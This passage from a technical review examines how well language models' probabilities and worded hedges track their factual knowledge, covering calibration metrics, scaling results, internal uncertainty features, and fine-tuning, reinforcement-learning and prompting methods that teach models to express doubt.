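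Fine-tuning without reinforcement learning might also teach a model to hedge. The researchers cite earlier work in which fine-tuning taught GPT-3 to state its confidence. rinna has released a Japanese model with 3.6 billion parameters in three versions: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with reinforcement learning as well. Sawada and colleagues report that fine-tuning raised the average score on the standard Japanese tests from 36.6 to 45.2, and reinforcement learning raised it to 46.4. Asking all three versions the same familiar and unfamiliar questions would show whether either kind of training makes the model hedge where it lacks the facts.

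## Whether token probabilities match accuracy as models grow

A base model that seldom hedges, like those Chen and colleagues tested, might still give low probabilities to its wrong answers. Software could then use those probabilities to flag doubtful answers. This works only if the probabilities match how often the model is right and differ between questions it can answer and questions it can't.

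### Expected calibration error

To measure calibration, researchers collect many of a model's answers, along with its confidence in each (the probability it gave that answer). They sort the answers into bins by confidence, then compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

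$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_m-\text{conf}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the total number of answers and $M$ the number of bins. Bin $m$ has $n_m$ answers, with accuracy $\text{acc}_m$ and average confidence $\text{conf}_m$. The table shows a made-up case with 100 answers and three bins.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
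| Below 1/3 | 50 | 20% | 10 (20%) | 0 points |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 30 | 60% | 15 (50%) | 10 points |
| Above 2/3 | 20 | 95% | 16 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 6 percentage points. No bin is underconfident, so the ECE also equals the model's average confidence (47%) minus its accuracy (41%).

Calibration errors can cancel out within a bin. Suppose the lowest bin combines 25 answers at 10% confidence with 25 at 30%, and five answers in each group are right. Both groups are off by 10 points, in opposite directions, but the bin's average confidence and its accuracy are both 20%.

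### Calibrated without being informed

A model that has learned only how common each answer is, like the baseline in Zucchet and colleagues' study, can have an ECE of zero. Suppose 20 of the 100 people in a test come from London and the other 80 come from 80 different cities. When asked for each person's city, the model answers "London" every time with 20% confidence and is right 20% of the time.

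An informed model has learned about 60 of these people. It answers for them with 95% confidence and gets 57 right. For the other 40, it guesses "London" with 20% confidence and gets eight right. Its ECE is also zero, but its confidence is now higher on the answers that are more likely to be right.

The Brier score can distinguish the two models. It is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, but a model that is right only 1% of the time can still score about 0.01 if it is always 1% confident. The fair comparison is therefore with a constant forecast equal to the model's own accuracy $a$, which scores $a(1-a)$.

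| | Frequencies only | Informed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 20 | 65 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Brier score of a constant forecast | 0.16 | 0.23 |

*Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes a way to compute confidence in factual statements in several languages. The method greatly improved calibration, but in languages with less training text, neither it nor the methods it was compared with could separate true statements from false ones well, so good calibration is of little use there.

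### Pythia on ordinary text, facts and exam questions

An early study of calibration and size came from Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*. They tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters on three tasks:

- predicting a token at a random position in ordinary text
- predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, as a test of facts
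- answering multiple-choice exam questions with four options

The ECE on ordinary text was below 10 percentage points at every model size, and size made little difference. Accuracy and calibration on facts both improved more clearly as the models grew.

On the exam, the Pythia models behaved like the frequencies-only model above. They all scored only slightly better than guessing, but the ECE fell steadily with size because the larger models were less confident. Zhu and colleagues suggest that larger models may be more aware of what they can't do. A simpler explanation is that the larger models had learned that each of the four letters is right about a quarter of the time. That would lower the ECE without helping anyone tell which answers to trust.

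The amount of training had similar effects. In copies of the 1.4-billion-parameter model saved during training, the ECE on ordinary text fell to a low level very early and stayed there while accuracy kept rising. On facts, copies from the first 1,000 steps were almost never right and were badly calibrated, while later copies were much more accurate and much better calibrated.

In more recent measurements, the error on ordinary text is far below 10 percentage points. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters on 96 web texts from August 2026, long after Pythia was trained. Their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 points. Seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters had errors of 0.6 to 1.3 points. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's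 error was 0.7 points lower than the smallest one's, so size helped a little, though even the smallest model's error was low.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also looked for systematic errors by fitting corrections to each model's predictions on some texts and testing them on others. Across 45 models, even the flexible corrections lowered the loss by less than 0.34%. A correction they didn't try might do better, so this doesn't rule out larger errors.

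Good calibration on web text is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated on facts, because most of the tokens don't state facts. If 2% of tokens stated facts and the model were overconfident by 30 points on them, they would add at most 0.6 points to the expected calibration error (ECE).

### Confidence in the meaning of an answer

When a question has a free-form answer, the model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". The probability of any one token or sentence therefore isn't the model's confidence in the answer.

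Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, got around this by sampling 50 responses to each question and grouping them by meaning, using another language model where necessary. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, the model's answer is Paris and its confidence is 70%. They tested models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters on trivia, hard factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. Base models were well calibrated in nearly every case when they answered directly, whether in a word or a sentence.

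Nobody trains base models for this, but the researchers argue that next-token training should produce it. Suppose that when a model gives its favourite answer 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Shifting probability to the other answers until the favourite has 60% would lower the average loss on those questions by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023$$

Training lowers the loss, so it should find an adjustment this simple. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would lower the loss. They assume, but do not fully prove, that training finds the adjustments that are easy for the model to learn.

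An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes anything, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Without that estimate, it has no basis for making particular first tokens more or less probable. Making the estimate should be possible for "What is the capital of France?" but much harder for a long calculation.

Tuning a model with rewards stops training from favouring accurate probabilities. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns none, "Paris" has a 70% chance of being right, and the only alternative has a 30% chance. A model that answers "Paris" with probability $p$ earns $0.7p + 0.3(1-p)$ on average. This is highest when $p$ is 1, so training favours a model that is 100% confident and 70% accurate. The cross-entropy loss is instead lowest at $p = 0.7$.

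Of three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and one with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated. The third, which had a further stage of direct preference optimization, was much worse. This stage trains a model to favour preferred answers over rejected ones. Many other instruction-tuned models were also miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

By contrast, Zhu and colleagues had found that supervised fine-tuning worsened the calibration of LLaMA 7B, and that reinforcement learning afterwards did little further harm. Overfitting may explain the conflict, because they made three training passes over a small set of examples, and calibration usually got worse with each pass. The theory of Nakkiran and colleagues doesn't imply that a model overfitted to a few examples will be well calibrated.

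Step-by-step reasoning can also make a model poorly calibrated, because the model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. On grade-school mathematics, base models that reasoned first were underconfident. For example, 30 of 50 attempts might reach the right answer while the other 20 give various wrong ones. In such cases the most common answer is almost always right, but the model's confidence in it is only 60%. The researchers tested reasoning only on mathematics, so the same may not hold for questions that mostly need recall.

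Model size made no clear difference to the calibration of base models that answered directly. Even models with 1 billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated. Smaller models got fewer questions right, but their sampled answers also agreed less often, so their confidence fell along with their accuracy. One exception was the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which was poorly calibrated when it answered mathematics questions in full sentences. It was also hard to train to predict its own answers, as expected from the theory.

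Developers seldom disclose how they trained their models, so Nakkiran and colleagues used accuracy as a stand-in for scale when they looked for a trend. Their results therefore can't separate the effect of parameter count from that of training data.

This kind of training matches a model's probabilities to how text continues, whether or not the text is true. If most writers repeat a misconception, a model can predict their sentences with well-calibrated probabilities and still be confidently wrong. For this reason, Nakkiran and colleagues expect calibration to fail on tests made up of common misconceptions.

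Calibration also gets worse as models write longer passages. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) tested base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters by having them continue Wikipedia articles and stories. It compared each model's average uncertainty while writing with its loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is calibrated. Uncertainty rose above the loss as the passages got longer, probably because a model sometimes picks a rare token and then has to continue from unfamiliar text. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced this gap by only about 11%, though it roughly halved the gap for computer code.

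### Choosing from a fixed list of answers

Size appears to matter much more in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026). The researchers used BEAR, the multiple-choice test from the Wikipedia experiment by Christoph and colleagues, whose answer options are statements such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". For each question, they rescaled the statements' probabilities to add up to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence.

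They tested ten next-token models and six models trained to fill in blanks, which were generally more overconfident. The calibration error in the table is a version of ECE in which every bin has the same number of answers. The last column is calculated from the accuracies.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.8% | 29.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
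| GPT-2 XL | 25.3% | 24.0 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| OPT 125M | 15.6% | 29.9 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| OPT 1.3B | 31.0% | 20.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| OPT 6.7B | 42.8% | 15.4 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2B | 50.0% | 11.3 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 7B | 62.4% | 7.7 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Kissling and colleagues compare the Brier scores with 0.25, the score for always being 50% confident. Most of the models beat that, but doing so is easy for a model that is right 13% of the time. A stricter baseline is the score a model would get by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. GPT-2 and the smallest OPT model do worse than this baseline, OPT 1.3B about matches it, and the three strongest models do clearly better. The small models' confidence may still rank their answers usefully, since overconfidence alone can produce a poor Brier score.

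The larger models are better calibrated mostly because they are right more often. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, average confidence is about 46% for the smallest OPT model and 58% for the largest. Accuracy rose by 27 points between the two, while confidence rose by only about 13. Training data also matters. Gemma 2B, which trained on far more text than the OPT models, did better than OPT 6.7B on every measure in the table.

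Asking each question in five wordings greatly improved calibration. In the best method, the researchers took the answer that the model chose with the lowest confidence. They then averaged the model's confidence in that answer over the five wordings, counting zero wherever it chose a different answer. The calibration error fell to 11.6 points for the smallest OPT model and 2.4 for the largest. However, this method may not report the model's best answer.

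These errors are much larger than those Nakkiran and colleagues found, partly because of the test. In 14 of BEAR's 60 types of question, 60 subjects share a list of 60 answers, and each answer is right once. A model that chooses the most famous name when unsure will be far too confident on these questions, even if its probabilities suit ordinary text, where famous names are common. The models may also be overconfident about unfamiliar people, as Zucchet and colleagues observed after the plateau. The number of options also affects the error. On another dataset, which has only four options per question, the next-token models' average error was 47.5 points, compared with 21.3 on BEAR.

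Kissling and colleagues also added markers of certainty or doubt to the statements, as in "Balach Marri possibly died in Afghanistan". A model that had learned what "possibly" means should spread its probability more evenly over the answers. Among the next-token models, "possibly" improved calibration only in OPT 6.7B and the two Gemma models, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. It slightly worsened calibration in the seven smaller models. "Certainly" made the three models that had improved more overconfident, as expected.

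Stating confidence as a number worked less well. Adding "I'm 0% confident that" or "I'm 100% confident that" worsened the calibration of all ten next-token models. The added phrases also reduced accuracy, by as much as 15 points for Gemma 7B. So the larger models responded only weakly to words of doubt in a sentence, and this doesn't show that they would produce such words when they lack a fact.

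### Whether confidence follows what the model has learned

Confidence can also reflect how hard a question looks. Most models can name the capital of France and few can name the birthplace of a minor official, so a model could have high confidence on the first question and low confidence on the second without any information about which facts it has stored.

*Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested this with copies of Olmo 3 saved during pretraining. On trivia questions, the 7-billion-parameter model had higher confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced its confidence with that of a much earlier copy, the figure was still 83%. The earlier copy's confidence can't reflect anything the model learned later, so most of the score must come from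 questions that are easy or hard for both.

The next comparison used only questions that one copy of the model got right and another got wrong. The copy that got the question right was more confident about 65% of the time at 7 billion parameters and 68% at 32 billion, where chance would give 50%. On questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the figures were 67% and 66%. Confidence follows what a model has learned, but only loosely, and the larger model had no consistent advantage.

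### What no model could predict and what this model misses

A model may be uncertain because the text could continue in several ways, or because it hasn't learned something that would settle the matter. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues separate these by splitting the loss into two parts:

$$L = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{no model could predict}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}_{\text{this model fails to capture}}$$

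$p$ is the true probabilities of the next token given the text so far, and $q$ is the model's. $H(p)$ is the loss of a model whose probabilities equal $p$, and $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the extra loss from using $q$ instead. Both losses are averages over many texts.

Suppose a model gives "heads" a probability of 50% after "The coin came up", and gives "Warsaw" 50% after "Marie Curie came from". If both are correct, the loss is 0.69 each time. No model could predict a fair coin better, but one that had learned where Curie came from could avoid nearly all the loss on "Warsaw". The 50% alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from chance or from missing knowledge. Even perfect calibration doesn't separate the two, because it only makes the model's average uncertainty equal to their sum.

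One way to detect missing knowledge is to train several models on the same text with different random seeds and see where they disagree. Averaging their predictions gives a lower loss than a typical model has alone, and the size of the improvement measures the disagreement. This method misses errors that all the models share. For example, if none of them has learned where a person comes from and they all guess "London" with the same probability, they don't disagree, so the gap in their knowledge goes undetected.

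Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement shrinks slowly as models grow. A tenfold increase in parameters reduced it by about 17% to 37%, depending on the model family. Between Pythia models with 14 million and 410 million parameters, disagreement fell by 37%, while the total avoidable loss fell by about 56%. Disagreement therefore accounted for about 8% of the avoidable loss in the smaller model and still only about 12% in the larger one, though these shares depend on an uncertain estimate of how predictable text is. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues had already reported regular trends of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2025). Ravanbakhsh and colleagues argue that such trends describe only the visible part of a model's missing knowledge.

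Training several models is expensive. Sharing part of the training saves money but makes their predictions more alike. Two models that share the first half of a training run would disagree an estimated 63% less than two trained entirely separately.

Training on more than about 25 bytes of text per parameter, or roughly six English tokens, made little difference to disagreement. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could test this only on their own models, which have at most 170 million parameters and predict text one byte at a time. They trained these models on up to 400 bytes per parameter, or about 100 tokens, whereas Ai2 pretrained its Olmicro models on about 2,000 tokens per parameter.

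## Why uncertainty inside a model does not become words, and what further training changes

When a small base model lacks a fact, its sampled answers usually differ, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the level of agreement among answers matches accuracy fairly well. But each answer is still worded as if the model had the fact. This happens because of what next-token training rewards, and several kinds of further training can change it.

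### Hedges as predicted text

During pretraining, a model learns hedges as it learns any other phrase, from how often writers use them in a given context. Writers hedge because they lack a fact, because sources disagree, or because they are being polite, and none of these reasons depends on which facts the model has stored.

Suppose the training text has many passages about where poets were born. In 2% of them the writer hedges ("nobody is sure where she was born"), and in the rest the writer names one of 200 equally common cities. A model has learned where a famous poet was born but not where a minor one was, and it hedges exactly as often as the writers do. The table shows the expected results of sampling 100 continuations about each poet.

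| | Famous poet | Minor poet |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations that hedge | 2 | 2 |
| Continuations that name a city | 98 | 98 |
| Different cities named | 1 | about 78 |

The model's ignorance about the minor poet shows only in the last row, as variation between samples, so a reader who sees one continuation can't detect it.

Training also works against a model that hedges more when it lacks a fact. If the model raised its hedging rate for the minor poet to 50% while writers kept to 2%, its average loss on the choice between hedging and naming a city would rise by

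$$0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.5} + 0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.5} \approx 0.60$$

That is a large penalty, and further training would push the rate back toward 2%. The writers' rate is low partly because people who don't know where a poet came from rarely write about it.

A base model could still hedge somewhat more often when it knows less about a subject. Suppose writers hedge about 6% of their statements on obscure poets and 1% of those on famous ones. The model knows less about the obscure poets and would also hedge more often about them, and any internal sign that a name is unfamiliar would help it predict the hedges. But its hedging rate would level off near 6%, however little it had learned. To test whether a model's own ignorance affects its hedging, a researcher would need to compare subjects the model has learned with subjects it hasn't, where writers hedge equally often about both.

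The courtly formulas in the Classical Chinese corpus are an extreme case. Chen and colleagues point out that these polite phrases look exactly like sincere admissions of ignorance, so the model cannot distinguish the two by their wording.

### Neurons that regulate confidence

Models do have internal parts that respond to uncertainty. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which other researchers had noticed earlier in the last layer of GPT-2. (A neuron here is one number inside a feed-forward layer, and entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.)

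Entropy neurons act through the final layer normalization, which rescales a vector of numbers before the model converts it into one score per token. These neurons add to the vector in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the scores. This increases the vector's overall magnitude, so the normalization shrinks everything else in it, and all the scores move closer together.

For example, suppose the part of the list that affects the scores has length 1, and three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. If the neuron adds an ignored component of length $\sqrt{3}$, the total length becomes $\sqrt{1+3} = 2$, and the rescaling halves the scores to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the model is less confident.

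To test these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. Models become very confident in the second half because they can continue the copy. When the researchers stopped one entropy neuron from rising above its usual level there, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, which showed that the neuron had been lowering the model's confidence. In ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss on correct predictions and prevented very large losses on confident wrong ones.

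Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in models ranging from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Llama 2 7B. In Pythia 410M they also identified "token frequency neurons", which move the model's predictions toward or away from each token's frequency in the training text. When a model has little other information, its predictions tend toward those frequencies.

This evidence is causal, because the researchers changed the neurons and measured the effect, but the effect is on next-token probabilities. An entropy neuron makes "perhaps" more probable only because it makes all unlikely tokens more probable, including the names of 199 wrong cities.

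### Features for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a signal that comes much closer to indicating that a model has no facts about a subject. They asked the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two details right, and as unknown if it got every detail wrong.

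They then examined the activations at the last token of each name with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into a sum of many directions, only a few of which are active at once. Across all four types of name, some directions were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. For example, a "known" direction responded to "Michael Jordan" and an "unknown" direction to "Michael Joordan". The clearest directions were in the middle layers. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, and the "unknown" directions were more active on these, as expected.

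Google trained the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions it couldn't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked this version 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined some of them. When they added the "unknown" direction to the 2-billion-parameter model's activations, it declined almost all of them, and it also declined questions about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent details about a player who doesn't exist.

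The push was about twice the size of the activations, so it doesn't show that the direction has this effect at its natural strength. The researchers got better evidence for that by altering the model's weights so that no part of the model could write to the "unknown" direction, which sharply reduced refusals. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The sparse autoencoders came from the base model, which had not yet been trained to decline questions. So the base model already separated familiar names from unfamiliar ones, and fine-tuning seems to have connected this existing signal to declining. In the base model, the "unknown" direction also reduced the attention that later layers paid to the name. A model normally uses this attention to retrieve facts about the name, so reducing it changes which facts the model produces. But pretraining gives the model little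 reason to output a statement that it doesn't know the answer.

The evidence for even smaller models is thin. In informal experiments, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B were asked for the freezing point of water, either under normal conditions or on an invented planet. For the invented planet, words such as "unknown" and "fictional" became more probable in certain layers, then less probable before the output. One attention head in the Llama model drew heavily on the invented name. Replacing the output of selected heads with their output on the question about normal conditions lowered the probability of these words by about 14% in Llama and 7% in Qwen. The intervention is causal, but it covers only a handful of prompts. The word list also included common words such as "made" and "up", and the Llama head may respond to any rare token.

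### Fine-tuning a model to state its confidence

In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) showed that a model can be trained directly to put its uncertainty into words. They fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, to answer arithmetic questions and state its confidence in each answer. They chose arithmetic because the problems that are hard for GPT-3 differ from those that are hard for people, so it couldn't succeed by imitating human expressions of doubt. The stated confidence was reasonably well calibrated, even on types of question that were not in the training examples, and GPT-3 was not simply reporting its token probabilities. However, GPT-3 is far larger than the models considered here, and the study tested arithmetic rather than factual recall.

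For models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, the clearest results come from Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, builds its training examples from the model's own answers:

1. Sample ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA.
2. For each answer, compute the share of the other nine that don't contradict it.
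3. Choose a hedge to match that share, from "impossible" (up to 10%) through "possible" (40% to 55%) and "likely" (55% to 70%) to "certain" (above 90%).
4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the hedged answers with the ordinary next-token loss.

The method makes the wording of each answer reflect the variation between samples, which a reader normally can't see. It doesn't require anyone to check whether the answers are right. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a similar principle.

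The researchers score an answer as 1 minus the gap between how confident it sounds and how consistent the model's samples are with it. They average the scores within each of ten bands of consistency, then average across the bands. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its gap averages about 0.5 across the bands. The table shows results on PopQA for three instruction-tuned models. Tülu 3 is Ai2's version of Llama 3.1.

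| Model | Plain prompt | Prompt that asks for doubt | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.78 |

The 13-billion-parameter model did nearly as well on two sets of questions it had not trained on (0.76 and 0.77). Its accuracy dropped by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the questions. Adding a sentence such as "It is likely." after each answer worked less well, especially for Tülu 3, which reached only 0.59.

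Answers can score well without being useful to a reader. Suppose seven of the ten samples name Woody Allen as a film's director and the other three each name someone different. Each of the seven agrees with six of the other nine, or 67%, so the hedge is "likely". The other three agree with none, so the training data labels those answers "impossible", even if one of them is correct. On PopQA, more than half of the tuned 13-billion-parameter model's answers used "impossible" or "almost impossible", though "I don't know" would describe the situation better.

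The wording of a hedge also affects readers. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues with 404 participants, cited by Chen and colleagues, "I'm not sure, but..." made people less inclined to agree with a system's answers. The impersonal "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning uses impersonal hedges.

A model whose samples consistently give the same wrong answer will learn to express certainty in that answer. Eikema and colleagues accept this because they aim to match the wording to the model's own probabilities. The limitation matters because instruction-tuned models are often overconfident.

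### Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback

Metacognition is the ability to judge one's own thinking or performance. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, add a measure of it to the reward. Their models first learn through supervised fine-tuning to put a confidence score after each sentence. In the reinforcement learning stage, a model generates a group of answers to each of 2,000 PopQA questions. An answer earns a higher reward if its confidence scores match the agreement between samples, if they match actual accuracy, if the answer is correct, and if it follows the format.

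The model must then estimate how well its own confidence scores matched. If $F_{\text{pred}}$ is this estimate and $F_{\text{gold}}$ the true figure, the quality of the self-assessment is

$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

When an answer's scores match better than the group's average, training multiplies that part of the learning signal by $1 + Z$. Suppose two answers beat the average by 0.2 each, and the true figure for each is 0.8. If the model estimates 0.9 for the first, $Z$ is 0.99 and the signal becomes 0.40. If it estimates 0.1 for the second, $Z$ is 0.51 and the signal becomes 0.30.

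Finally, a separate language model rewrites the trained model's numerical confidence scores as hedges, such as "my best guess is" or "I could easily be wrong". The rewriting model doesn't have to be large, since Qwen3-8B worked about as well as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

The table gives average scores over ten question sets, using a refined version of the measure above. The next part describes the method used in the prompting column.

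| Model | Original | Prompting | Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Reinforcement learning without self-assessment | With self-assessment, as numbers | With self-assessment, as words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

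The final scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models were almost the same, though the smaller model answered fewer questions correctly (50% against 57%). A small model can apparently learn to report its confidence about as faithfully as a larger one, even though it has less factual knowledge.

Liu and colleagues say that the self-assessment improves results by up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which ordinary reinforcement learning unexpectedly made slightly worse. In the other three models, ordinary reinforcement learning alone produced most of the improvement, and self-assessment added 0.07.

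Their comparison with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is also less favourable to that method than the original study was. The method cut Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy from 49% to 32% and Qwen3-8B's from 55% to 38%, but left Llama 3.1 8B's at 31%. These averages include mathematics and multiple-choice questions, which are very different from the short factual questions used in the fine-tuning.

### Asking for doubt in the prompt

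Prompting changes no parameters, so any improvement it brings must come from an ability the model already had. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on the same ten sets of questions. Without a request to express uncertainty, most models sounded almost completely certain even when their sampled answers differed. Simple requests helped a little, and their exact wording made little difference on average.

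The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write system prompts, which are instructions that apply to a whole conversation. The prompts described the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity" and gave examples of hedges. On PopQA, they raised Qwen2.5 1.5B's score from 0.51 to about 0.64 and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.53 to about 0.73.

Most of the small model's improvement came from the examples of hedges. Prompts with the examples but without the description of metacognition raised its score to 0.60, and raised Llama 3.1 70B's to 0.68 or 0.69. The larger model gained more overall, but the two models come from different families, and size had little effect elsewhere. With the best simple request for each set of questions, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters averaged 0.59, 0.61 and 0.62.

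*MetaFaith* also covers two base models and three stages in the training of Tülu 3. The last column uses whichever prompt scored best on each set of questions, so the gains look somewhat larger than they would with a single prompt.

| Model | No request for doubt | Best simple prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.47 | 0.53 |
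| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after preference optimization | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may help models follow a request to express uncertainty, because the scores rise across the last three rows. The rise is only 0.03 over two stages, and without such a request the score fell slightly. This reinforcement learning rewarded correct results on tasks with checkable answers, so there is no particular reason to expect it to teach the model to hedge.

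A base model's wording may sometimes follow its uncertainty. Across sets of questions and prompts, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B sounded more confident where its samples agreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would be a perfect match in order). This was the highest of all 16 models, while the instruction-tuned version had a correlation of −0.09. The base Qwen model reached only 0.14, so the pattern doesn't hold for all base models. The correlation also compares averages for whole sets of questions, so it may partly reflect that writers sound more certain about some subjects than others.

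### Tests below three billion parameters

Few of these experiments include models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. The main examples above are Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5 1.5B, and all three were instruction-tuned before they were tested for refusals or hedges. *I Don't Know* (Cohen, Dobler and colleagues, 2024) covers the widest range of small sizes. Its experiments started from base models, including Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

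They added one special token to the vocabulary to stand for "I don't know", then continued pretraining for about 1 billion tokens with a modified loss. When the model's top prediction is right, training rewards it as usual and penalizes any probability on the special token. When the top prediction is wrong, part of the target moves from the right token to the special one. The share that moves is

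$$\lambda = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{p_{\text{top}}}\right)$$

If a model gives "Paris" a 40% probability and "Warsaw" 10% after "Marie Curie came from", $\lambda$ is 0.375, and training pushes the model toward 62.5% for "Warsaw" and 37.5% for the special token. This training uses no labels beyond the text itself, and no questions, ratings or reinforcement learning.

On PopQA, the original Mistral 7B got 35.5% of the questions right and the rest wrong. After this training, it attempted only about 26% of the questions, getting 20.5% of the total right and about 6% wrong. The training removed most of the wrong answers but also more than two-fifths of the right ones. The result was much better on TriviaQA, where wrong answers fell from 48% to about 20% with no loss of right ones.

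Much of this was possible without further training. Cohen and colleagues also discarded the original model's answer whenever the probability of its first token fell below a chosen threshold. On PopQA, that left 20.6% right and about 11% wrong. The model's probabilities already contained most of the information, and further training improved on it and moved it into the output.

Among the Pythia models, the share of questions answered correctly after training rose steadily with size. It collapsed in the two smallest models, with 70 million and 160 million parameters, probably because they predict the next token wrongly so often that the modified loss trains them to predict the special token almost everywhere. The precision of the answers that models attempted rose only slightly with size.

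The model outputs a special token rather than a sentence expressing doubt, though software could easily display the token as such a sentence. The experiment also doesn't show whether models this small could learn to choose between "probably" and "possibly".

### Does expressed doubt require reinforcement learning?

Chen and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training, such as RLHF, to say "I don't know." This could mean either that the models they tested did not learn to express doubt from text prediction alone, or that only reinforcement learning can teach a model to do so.

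The hedge counts from the eight base models support the first claim, within the limits already described. The argument about writers' hedging rates gives a reason to expect the same pattern in larger base models trained on similar text. Newer base models are a poor test because their pretraining data may include assistant-like text.

The second claim is wrong. Lin et al. and Eikema et al. used supervised fine-tuning, and Cohen et al. changed only the pretraining loss. Chen et al. cite the GPT-3 result themselves, so their position is better read as a claim about explicit training in general.

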